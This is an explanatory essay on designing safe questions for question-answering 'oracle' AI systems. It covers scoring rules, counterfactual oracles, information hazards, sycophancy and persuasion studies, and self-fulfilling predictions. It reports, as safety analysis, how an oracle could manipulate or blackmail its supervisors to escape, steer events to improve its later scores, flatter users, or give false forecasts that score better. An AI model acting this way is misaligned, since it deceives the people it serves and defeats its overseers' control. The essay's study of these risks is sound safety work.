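# Choosing safe questions to put to oracle-style AI systems

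## What an oracle AI is and what a question to it consists of

An oracle AI, or oracle for short, is an AI system designed to answer questions and to act on the world in no other way. The name goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about such systems. (In computability theory, an oracle is instead an imaginary device that solves a given class of problems in a single step.) Narrow oracles already exist. For example, a pocket calculator answers arithmetic questions far better than any person, and people don't consider it dangerous.

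Researchers who write about oracles mostly mean a system that could answer questions in any field better than human experts do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) started from the view that there is no strong reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level. A system well beyond that level would have great power to steer the future towards its goals, and its designers may have got those goals wrong. Getting them right had already proved considerably harder than expected. They saw restricting the system to answering questions as a more modest approach, but they also found many problems with it and spent much of the paper criticising methods of control.

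Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with other designs. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises the chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. The oracle's advantage over the genie is that people can contain it more easily. Anyone prepared to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask for a blueprint instead and inspect it before building anything. But an oracle is hardly less powerful than a genie, because one that can explain how to do a thing gives its owner much of what a genie would. The owner can also misuse an oracle that works as intended. Bostrom thought the ranking of the designs by safety was less obvious than it looks.

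Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to the idea that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that it has to plan what to learn, distil its evidence, and pick one answer from an enormous space of possible ones. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice a goal at work because the brain, the watch and the habit of looking at it stay in the background. *Dreams of Friendliness* concludes that the optimisation has to be there, whatever one calls it, and has to be very powerful. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the optimisation must extend to the world outside the machine. A chess program searches hard for a good move but doesn't optimise for who wins the tournament. Much of the later work on questions in effect accepts Yudkowsky's point and tries to make what the oracle optimises harmless.

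An oracle AI can do harm in three ways even if it only answers questions. A hazardous answer is true, and does harm because someone now knows it. A manipulative answer is chosen for its effect on the reader rather than for its truth. A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause what it predicts. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of a forecast that a stock will rise, which prompts investors to bid up the price.

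### The four parts of a question

A question to an oracle includes more than its wording. Someone who asks "What will this company's share price be in three months?" must also decide which answers to permit, how to score the answer, and what to do once it arrives. Each of these decisions can change which answer the oracle has an incentive to give.

The wording of a question about a company's share price may leave unclear whether "the price" means the closing price on a given day, and how to treat the answer if the company splits its shares or a rival buys it in the second month. A human analyst would fill these gaps with common sense, but if a machine is to score the answer, somebody must fill them beforehand. A small change in wording can also turn the question into a different kind of request. For example, answering "Why will the price change?" requires an explanation, which gives the reader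 far more to act on than a number does.

The permitted answers might be "up" and "down", every whole-dollar price below $1,024, or free text of any length. "Up or down" carries one bit of information, the list of prices carries ten, and a written report carries many thousands. A short list leaves less room for a message that manipulates the reader, but it also tells the asker less. The list also conveys part of the question. If the permitted answers are company names, and the reward depends on how well the named company's stock does over the next week compared with the others, the question is "which of these stocks will do best?", even if nobody typed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point and add that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could work out what the asker wants without a description of the reward. In their view, the list and the reward function together define the question.

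A reward is a number that the oracle is designed to maximize, and a scoring rule determines the reward for each answer. The asker wants the oracle's honest estimate to earn the highest expected reward, and a rule with that property is called a proper scoring rule. For a quantity F and an answer o, Armstrong and O'Rourke define it as a function S(F, o) whose expected value is greatest when o = E(F), the probability-weighted average of the values F might take. A common example is the quadratic score, −(F − o)², which is zero for a perfect forecast and gives four times the penalty when the error doubles.

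Some numbers show why this favours honesty. Say the oracle gives a 40% chance to a price of $80, a 30% chance to $100 and a 30% chance to $160, so that E(F) is $110. The expected quadratic score of any answer o works out as −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)². The variance, here 1,140, reflects how uncertain the price is, and the choice of o does nothing to it. The other term is zero at $110 and negative everywhere else, so any shading of the answer costs something. Two other rules that an asker might have picked give different results:

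| Answer | Expected quadratic score | Expected score if the score is minus the size of the miss | Expected score if an exact hit earns 1 and a miss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | −2,040 | −30 | 0.4 |
| $100 | −1,240 | −26 | 0.3 |
| $110 | −1,140 | −30 | 0 |

The question's wording and the oracle's beliefs are the same in every column. The best answer is $110 under the quadratic score, $100 (the median) when the score is minus the size of the miss, and $80 (the likeliest single price) when only exact hits count. None of these is a lie, but an asker who reads "$80" without considering the scoring rule will probably misunderstand it.

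All this assumes that the answer cannot move the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke derive the quadratic score from a general formula, g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), which gives a proper scoring rule for any strictly convex differentiable function g. Setting g(o) = o² gives 2oF − o², which differs from the quadratic score only by the term F². They can ignore that term because the oracle has no influence over it. If the oracle could influence the price, the two rules would create different incentives. Under the quadratic score, a perfect forecast scores zero at any price, so the oracle would gain by making the price predictable. Under 2oF − o², a perfect forecast scores F², so the oracle would gain by driving the price up.

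Whether the answer can move the price depends on what the asker commits to do with it. If the asker seals the forecast until the three months are over, it can't influence the price, but it also loses most of its use. If the asker publishes it, any investor can respond. If the asker trades on it privately, the influence falls somewhere in between, depending on how much money the asker has. The counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer, is meant to keep this influence out of the scoring while still letting people read most of its answers. A commitment can also determine whether an answer can be scored. An answer to "What will the price be if the company buys its main rival?" can be scored only if the company buys the rival, because otherwise there is no outcome to compare it with.

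An episode begins when the oracle is asked a question and ends when its answer is scored. After that, the oracle is meant to have no stake in anything that happens. In the share price example, the episode lasts three months. Nobody asks the oracle another question during that time, so the forecast takes a long time to recoup its cost. A question about the price in thirty years would need either a thirty-year episode or some way of estimating the outcome early.

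The restriction matters because an oracle that cared about its total score on a series of quarterly forecasts could answer this quarter's question in a way that nudged the company towards a more predictable business, making its later forecasts score better. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about a related case, in which each answer in a series is safe on its own but the series as a whole leads to the oracle's release. Most of the proposals rely heavily on the assumption that the oracle cares only about its episodic reward, but giving it such a reward doesn't guarantee this.

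### An oracle that can always get out

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case instead of estimating how dangerous an oracle's answers would be. In their model, the box is perfect, so the answer is the only channel to the outside, and the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. They describe its situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards. In the starting state, just after somebody has asked the question, the oracle chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. An ordinary output o leads to the end of the episode and whatever reward the answer earns. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which brings the maximum possible reward, strictly more than the oracle can get in any other way. An oracle that maximises reward will therefore choose e, however the ordinary answers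 are scored.

As examples of e, the two authors mention social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers whose remote effects happen to end in the oracle's release. In the share-price example, it is hard to see how a number alone could do this, but easier to imagine if twenty pages of reasoning came with it. If the company runs the oracle, though, even a number might be enough, because a forecast of collapse could push worried managers to deploy the system before they had finished testing it.

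They defend this pessimistic assumption by arguing that nobody knows how powerful such systems will become, how easily an answer can manipulate a person, or what precautions users will take, and that a design that works in the hardest case will also work in easier ones. As evidence that e might exist, they cite informal role-playing experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to talk a supervisor into letting it out and succeeded surprisingly often. This evidence is weak, but the argument doesn't need it, since the model stipulates e and makes no claim about how likely it is. The model is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because it assumes a perfect box and an oracle that pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. An oracle that had picked up some other goal in training could fail in ways the model leaves out.

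Within its limits, the model is useful because it leaves so few things to change. A designer can ensure that e gets no reward, as in the counterfactual oracle, or remove e from the set of possible outputs, as in the low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance.

### A contest for safe and useful questions

Both designs aim for safety by restricting what people can ask. The asker can't put any question they like to the oracle, or clarify terms through a long conversation with it. In the post *Contest* (2019), Stuart Armstrong offered $1,000 for suggestions of questions that were both safe and useful, meaning that they would get information out of an oracle without increasing the risk. Safety alone is not so hard to achieve. Arbital's wiki entry *Oracle* mentions a system that might safely report that a theorem has a proof in set theory, but adds that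 nobody can see how to save the world with it.

Armstrong set aside $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle and $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth one. He could divide the remaining $300 among the entries that did not win, and he said he would look mainly for innovative ideas that don't quite work. Entrants could post as many questions as they liked, as comments, until the end of 31 August 2019 in any time zone. They had to name the design each question was for.

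After reading some of the early entries, Armstrong added a requirement that entrants specify how long each episode would last and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle would run once per episode and had to receive its reward by the end of it, so a question about a distant result needed a way to estimate that result in time. Entrants generally could not use more than one oracle on the same problem, and anyone who wanted to had to explain why it would work. Armstrong had also suggested that entrants describe what the oracle would be trying to maximise or predict, and how its users would behave.

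The comments included objections as well as entries. One reader thought the scheme incredibly dangerous if the oracle had any ulterior motive, especially if it wanted to give future oracles more influence over the world. Another pointed out that an oracle that cares about its performance in general, not only on the current question, has an incentive to make the next question easier. Both objections concern an oracle that cares about more than the current episode, and careful wording doesn't address either.

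### How far language models fit

A chat assistant built on a language model is much like an oracle, since text goes in and text comes out. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, it is an agent whose available actions are all the texts it could produce. Many current systems no longer fit that description. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond the human level, lists some recent feats of AI systems. One is a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Writing these is more or less oracle work. But the list also includes moving a 500,000-line body of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. Jobs like these involve running programs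 and acting on the results, so a system that does them can do more than give answers.

Even an assistant that only talks differs from this picture of an oracle in other ways. Its users can ask follow-up questions at any time, so its work doesn't divide neatly into episodes. Its rewards came during training, and usually nobody waits three months to score a particular reply. Genewein and colleagues open their report by encouraging human readers to ask an AI assistant for a summary suited to their interests and for an assessment of how well the arguments have held up since. This ordinary request has a wording, but it permits any text as an answer and has no scoring rule, and the reader has committed to nothing.

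## Answers that are dangerous to know and answers that manipulate the reader

Hazardous answers and manipulative answers need separate treatment, because a precaution against one often does nothing about the other.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper leaves false information aside because many of the ways it does harm are obvious. A hazardous answer is an information hazard that comes from an oracle. Suppose a bank asks an oracle whether its payment software has a flaw that would let an outsider take money, and the oracle accurately describes one. The bank has the answer it wanted, but a thief who obtains the description can use it too.

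Whether an answer is manipulative depends on how the oracle chose it. One test is whether the oracle would have given the same answer if its effect on the reader had been different. An honest oracle reports the flaw whether it expects the bank to repair it or ignore it. An oracle that reports it because a frightened bank will hand over control of the payment system fails the test, even though the flaw is real. That report is both hazardous and manipulative. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into its definition of honesty. Under that definition, the data, the prior and the type of model determine the predictor's outputs, and preferences about the outputs' effects play no part. However, a reader who has only the text of an answer can't run the test.

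The form of an answer also affects how dangerous it is to know. Working code that exploits the flaw is a data hazard in Bostrom's terms. The remark that a customer can claim the same refund twice is an idea hazard, since a competent thief can work out the details. A ranking of already published flaws by the money they expose is an attention hazard, because it saves the thief a search even though it contains nothing secret. Bostrom also describes an evocation hazard, where a vivid presentation sets off a state of mind that a dry account of the same facts would not. This comes close to manipulation, and the difference again depends on why the oracle writes that way. It is manipulating the bank's board if it writes vividly because a calm report would leave them unmoved, but not if it does so only because the texts it learned from were vivid.

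### True answers chosen to sway the reader

An oracle can manipulate its reader even if it is asked to state only truths. Suppose the bank asks what it should know about a software supplier, and the oracle knows two hundred facts but reports only ten. Reading about ten late deliveries would lead the bank to one decision, and reading about ten industry awards would lead it to another. If the oracle chooses the ten facts in order to produce a particular decision, its answer is manipulative even if every sentence is accurate.

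Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyzed how biased selection of examples affects a reader who reasons correctly but assumes the examples are a fair sample. Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to give answers that fit the user's views, often at the expense of truth. In their model, a user forms a guess h* about how something works and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot draws its next example from the real process, while a sycophantic one draws it from p(d | h*), the distribution of examples one would expect if the guess were right.

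In a made-up example of this effect, a reader is trying to work out the rule behind some number sequences and thinks "any even numbers" and "even numbers that go up by two" are equally likely. One in ten even-number sequences goes up by two. The reader mentions the narrower rule, and the chatbot presents 8-10-12. That sequence is ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so the reader's probability for that rule rises from 50% to 91%, and a second such example raises it to 99%. If the real rule is "any even numbers", a random example would have refuted the narrower one nine times in ten. Each reader grows surer of the guess they began with, although Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across many such readers does not change.

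They then tested this on 557 online participants, who had three rounds with OpenAI's chatbot GPT-5.1-Chat to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started from 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each round, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
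|---|---|---|
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm every guess. The gap between it and random selection is large, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. For finding the rule, the smaller gap between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. The task was also abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat advice on a marriage or an investment.

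Nobody told the default chatbot to flatter anyone, and the experiment can't show that it chose its examples for their effect, but the damage to the asker was the same as if it had. Askers can reduce the problem by stating in the question how to select the facts. "List the supplier's ten largest contracts and whether it delivered each on time" gives the oracle far less freedom than "What should we know?", and a random draw from a complete list gives it even less.

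A request for "the most influential answer you can give in under 1,000 words" is a stranger case, because the asker wants the oracle to choose its text by the effect on readers. An oracle that complies fails the test for manipulation while doing exactly what the asker wanted. Treating the question as a request to forecast which text would have the most influence doesn't solve the problem, because the oracle can report that forecast only by printing the text, which exposes whoever reads it to its influence.

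Milder requests can also ask for an answer chosen by its effect. A person might, for example, ask for the argument most likely to get them to exercise. They have specified the effect they want, so they can notice if the argument pushes them towards something else. Asking for what is "most influential" doesn't specify which effect is wanted, so any answer that caused a large change in the world would count as good.

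### What the asker can settle before a hazardous answer arrives

Honesty does not make a hazardous answer safe, so other precautions are needed. The asker can take some of them in advance, when deciding what to ask.

The bank can decide who will read the answer. The same description of a flaw is useful to the three engineers who maintain the software and dangerous on a public website. Bostrom points out that a hazard is always a hazard to somebody, so information that helps the police make an arrest is a risk to the criminal. Knowledge can also harm the person who has it. For example, a blackmailer has no hold over a target who doesn't know the incriminating material exists. So a smaller readership is usually safer, but even the asker would do better not to read some answers.

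It also matters whether an answer can be made harmless after someone has read it. People can't forget on request, and deleting a file doesn't remove the copies, but the bank can make the information worthless by repairing the flaw. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, one of Bostrom's examples of a data hazard, has no comparable point after which it is safe to release. The bank should therefore have engineers ready before it asks, and keep the description from everyone else until the repair is finished. These arrangements have to come first because a late attempt at secrecy can backfire. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

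Finally, the asker can narrow the question. "Does the software have a flaw of this kind?" can be answered with a yes or a no. The answer to "Which of its forty modules contains the flaw?" reveals more, and the answer to "How would someone exploit it?" is what a thief needs. The engineers may need only the module's name, since they can find the rest themselves. But a series of narrow questions can reveal as much as a broad one, because twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one possibility among 1,048,576.

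All of this requires the asker to guess how dangerous an answer will be before seeing it. That is easy enough for questions about software flaws but much harder for questions about basic biology or physics, where the danger may come from a discovery nobody expected.

### A check on the answer itself

Bengio and colleagues propose checking each of the oracle's answers before anyone sees it. The check is part of a design they call the Scientist AI, whose central component, the predictor, assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language. They intend to train the predictor so that nothing favours one version of it over another because of the effects of its released answers. Separate code around the predictor decides whether to release each answer.

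The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as "someone steals more than a million dollars through a flaw in payment software this year". When the predictor has produced an answer q, the code obtains two more probabilities from it. One is the probability of H if the system releases q, and the other is the probability of H if it returns "no prediction" instead. The code turns both into log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and takes the difference:

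Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing)

Here Q is the predictor and c is the context, which can include the history of earlier questions. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the oracle withholds the answer. Δ measures only the risk that the answer adds, so the oracle doesn't withhold an answer just because the world is already dangerous.

Log-odds make the check most sensitive to rare harms. If the designers set the threshold α at 0.5, the system withholds an answer that raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.2%, because this adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. It releases an answer that raises the probability from 50% to 60%, which adds only about 0.41, although the increase in percentage points is a hundred times larger. Erring in this direction is probably right for catastrophes that are very unlikely to begin with, but a designer who cares about the expected number of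 thefts might find it perverse.

Both probabilities come from the predictor that produced the answer, so if it underestimates the harm, the check lets the answer through. Bengio and colleagues reply that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that their kind of training is unlikely to produce one. This reply fits slow, complicated harms, such as a system escaping human oversight, better than it fits hazardous answers, because a single accurate description of something dangerous may be enough to cause harm. The paper's guarantee explicitly excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

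The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate harmful use of an honest predictor, or adversarial questions written to trick the system. The check may still stop a thief's question, since the predicted harm of releasing an answer includes what its readers will do with it. But the argument doesn't prevent an operator from picking a useless definition of H or switching the check off.

Small risks can also accumulate. Suppose the odds of H start at one in a million and each of a thousand answers adds 0.01 to the log-odds, far below the threshold. If these additions sum, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, and the probability of H rises to roughly 2%. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues separate the threshold for each answer from a limit on the excess risk of the whole deployment. They say designers must check or assume that the limit holds, because the rule for single answers doesn't ensure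 it. One option they mention is a risk budget that each release draws on.

The comparison with silence assumes that silence is the cautious choice, which may not be true when a doctor urgently needs to know whether two drugs interact. Bengio and colleagues accept that such settings need a separate analysis. Silence can also reveal information. If the system answers every question about payment software except one, a thief learns where to look for a weakness.

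### The argument that an oracle would manipulate its readers

The worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, in which some output always leads to the oracle's release, packs several claims into one. Spelled out, the argument for expecting manipulation has four premises:

1. The oracle gains more from some effect of its answer than it would from answering well.
2. At least one permitted answer has that effect.
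3. The oracle can find that answer.
4. Someone reads it.

If all four are true, an oracle that maximises its gain will give the manipulative answer. The argument fails if the question makes any one of them false.

The idea that the oracle gains from an effect on the world is the least obvious of these. An oracle can forecast a share price without any interest in what investors do with the forecast. However, an interest in accuracy alone may be enough to create such a gain when a prediction can help make itself true. Training can create another gain. Many chatbots learn partly from human ratings, and Bengio and colleagues observe that this rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that participants judged sycophantic responses to be of higher quality, trusted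 the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A good rating is a much smaller gain than escape, but a model can get one by pleasing the reader. Questions whose answers a machine can score without human opinion, for instance by checking a proof, remove the gain from pleasing the reader.

One may also doubt that any text could make a careful supervisor do something drastic. The only manipulation by existing systems that Armstrong and O'Rourke mention is much weaker, namely news aggregators that reinforce their users' opinions by feeding them agreeable stories. A short list of permitted answers makes a manipulative text less likely to reach the supervisor, because the asker can first strike out anything that looks dangerous. It also excludes many answers that are dangerous to know, since a list of company names has no room for exploit code. The asker can still misjudge an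 answer that looks harmless but is dangerous because of how the reader would react to it, such as "this company will collapse".

Even if a manipulative text exists, the oracle needs a good model of its reader to find it among an enormous number of others. An oracle trained only on mathematics would presumably be bad at this. But most questions people want answered concern human affairs, and language models learn from human writing. The asker can make the search harder by leaving out who they are, what they believe and what they hope to hear. This is a weak defence against the arbitrarily intelligent oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, which could infer a lot from the question alone, but it may work well against current systems.

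An oracle is useless if nobody ever reads its answers. People can still read some of the counterfactual oracle's answers, but it can earn a reward only when a machine, and no person, sees the answer. The machine could then become a target for manipulation, so Armstrong and O'Rourke make their safety claim on the condition that nobody, including the oracle, can manipulate the automated scoring system.

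Blocking this argument does not prevent hazardous answers in general. A counterfactual oracle with no incentive to influence its readers would still accurately describe the bank's flaw to anyone who asked.

### How persuasive current systems are

The best recent evidence about persuasive ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was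 an AI or a human. They compared participants' changes of opinion with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions further than any human group did. Their lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over the best performers in a persuasion tournament and 5.9 over professional canvassers. The strongest opponents were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them by 4.6 points. Of these debaters, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed their gap with the AI, measured within the same study, from 6.0 points to 4.1.

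When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group vanished. Its replies had previously averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

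An asker could take this as a reason to request short answers with few claims, and to check those claims instead of trusting a general feeling of having learned something. The benefit is limited, since the capped AI was still as persuasive as world-class debaters after coaching. The cap also changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much brevity alone would help.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk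 from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

These results support the manipulation argument's premises that persuasive answers exist and that an AI can find them, at least for effects of this size. Getting a supervisor to release a system is much harder than shifting a stranger's view of a policy by a dozen points, and the participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to the conversation. An oracle that answers once and takes no follow-up questions would also have less opportunity to persuade. The experiments do not test whether an oracle gains from persuading anyone, because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade.

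### Sycophancy and the wording of the question

Sycophancy is more informative about motive, since models do it without being told to persuade. It also depends on how users phrase their messages. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) systematically varied how certain the user sounded, whether the message used the first person, and whether it affirmed or denied a claim. According to a summary of the paper, sycophancy was substantially higher for messages that were not questions, rose steadily with the user's expressed certainty, and increased further with first-person wording. Asking "Is this supplier reliable?" is therefore a better way to consult a model than saying "I'm convinced that this supplier is reliable." Dubois and colleagues also found that turning such statements into questions before the model answered worked more reliably than telling it not to be sycophantic.

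Other experiments have had similar results. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared opinions stated in the first person with the same opinions attributed to somebody else. All seven models they tested were more sycophantic towards the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. Batista and Griffiths report in their literature review that simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led these models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time.

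Some results on whether models agree too readily with users are hard to interpret. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, concerns questions that end with a tag such as "right?", which fall between a question and a statement. It describes an earlier experiment in which models leaned towards "no" when a classification task asked them to agree with something, but that experiment couldn't separate disagreement from a preference for the word "no". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises earlier studies for varying only a few features of the prompt and for mostly reporting just the rate at which a model changes its answer. That rate doesn't distinguish a model that abandons a mistake because the user was right from one that gives up a correct answer.

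The subject of the question also seems to matter. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the results may partly reflect how people phrase questions on these topics.

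A model that agrees with a user may be trying to please or, more innocently, treating the user's opinion as evidence. If a nurse says she believes a patient has measles, a sensible adviser should consider measles more likely than before. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses experiments to distinguish the two explanations, attributing the same endorsement to the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a reference work, and sometimes setting a professor's answer against the user's. If models were only weighing evidence, they should usually favour the professor's answer.

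*BASIL* (2025) reports a related comparison, in which models' stated beliefs moved significantly towards the user's belief when the prompt stated it, compared both with a prompt that mentioned no belief and with one that attributed the belief to a third party. This is hard to explain as a response to evidence alone, unless the models had some reason to think users better informed than other people. So the shift seems to depend partly on the belief being the user's own.

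That still doesn't establish a motive. Batista and Griffiths list several possible causes. A model may treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, may have learned in training that agreement earns higher ratings, or may simply continue a text in the direction it was already going. Late in the model's internal processing, a stated opinion may also override what the model has learned. Only the ratings explanation involves anything like a gain from the reader's reaction, and that gain came during training. It doesn't follow that the model is seeking anything when it answers a particular user.

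Each of these explanations depends on the model knowing the questioner's opinion. Leaving that opinion out of the question therefore helps whichever explanation is correct, provided that the model can't infer it from earlier messages or from the phrasing. Leaving it out would not affect an oracle that stood to gain from something other than agreement.

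## Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle can gain from its readers' reaction even if nobody rates its answers. Suppose a machine scores it only for accuracy, and it is asked whether a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If savers read that a run is likely, some of them will withdraw their money, and this changes the outcome against which the machine scores the forecast.

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it correct, and self-defeating if announcing it makes it wrong. A public warning of a bank run can be self-fulfilling. A public answer to "Which share on this exchange is the most undervalued?" tends to be self-defeating, because investors buy the share until it is no longer undervalued. The sociologist Robert Merton, who popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it more narrowly.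 *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) quotes his definition, which requires the belief to be false at first and to come true because of the behaviour it causes.

The theory of proper scoring rules leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks can influence the event.

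### The reaction function

Let p be the probability that the oracle announces, and let the reaction function g(p) be the probability of the event once people have heard p. If nobody reacts, g is flat. A slope of 0.5 means that raising the forecast by ten percentage points makes the event five percentage points more likely. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the announcement, so that g(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of g.

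Social scientists argued for decades about whether a correct public forecast is possible. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the dispute to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that such a forecast was impossible. Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, replied with a proof based on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, let g(p) be the probability of the event once the forecast p is public. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the graph of g starts on or above the diagonal line g(p) = p and ends on or below it. If g is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

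If people's response to a forecast is not continuous, there may be no forecast that remains correct once they respond to it. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised case in which officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large Covid wave exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. Any forecast up to 50% therefore leads to a certain wave, and any higher forecast leads to none, so every forecast is wrong. Suppose instead that the officials' chance of acting rises steadily from zero to one as the forecast goes from 49% to 51%. A forecast of 50% is then correct, but it is hardly useful because it reflects only how undecided the officials are. They cannot learn from it whether distancing works.

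A question can also have several self-consistent forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If the AI publishes p, the actual probability becomes g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. The AI could announce any of the three and be right. If the slope of g stays between −1 and 1 by some margin, there is only one self-consistent forecast. Several can exist only if readers overreact, so that somewhere a one-point rise in the forecast moves the probability by at least a point.

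### A false forecast that scores better than the true one

Even when there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, a proper scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.3 if nobody reads a forecast, and a probability of g(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p if the oracle announces p. Announcing 0.3 raises the probability to 0.35, which makes the forecast wrong. Announcing 0.35 raises it to 0.375, and further corrections approach 0.4, which is the only self-consistent forecast because it is the only solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

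Now let the machine charge the oracle a quadratic loss, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. The expected loss is

g(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − g(p))p² = g(p) − 2p·g(p) + p².

Substituting 0.2 + 0.5p for g(p) gives 0.2 + 0.5p − 0.4p − p² + p², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p. The honest forecast of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0 has the lowest expected loss, 0.2, but it is false because the event then has a probability of 0.2. A reader who believes this forecast will take no precautions against something that happens one time in five.

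As with the share price, the expected loss is the squared error of the forecast, (g(p) − p)², plus the remaining uncertainty, g(p)(1 − g(p)).

| Forecast | Probability after the announcement | Squared error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.1600 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.2100 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.0025 | 0.2275 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.24 |
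| 1 | 0.70 | 0.0900 | 0.2100 | 0.30 |

This time the oracle can also reduce the remaining uncertainty by making the event less likely and therefore easier to predict. A forecast of 0 adds 0.04 in error but removes 0.08 in uncertainty. So a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty once the forecast influences the event.

The logarithmic score has the same problem as the quadratic rule. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that large language model training uses the same measure. A forecast of 0 gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs, so the oracle can't report 0. The report with the best expected score is about 18%, and the event then has a probability of about 29%.

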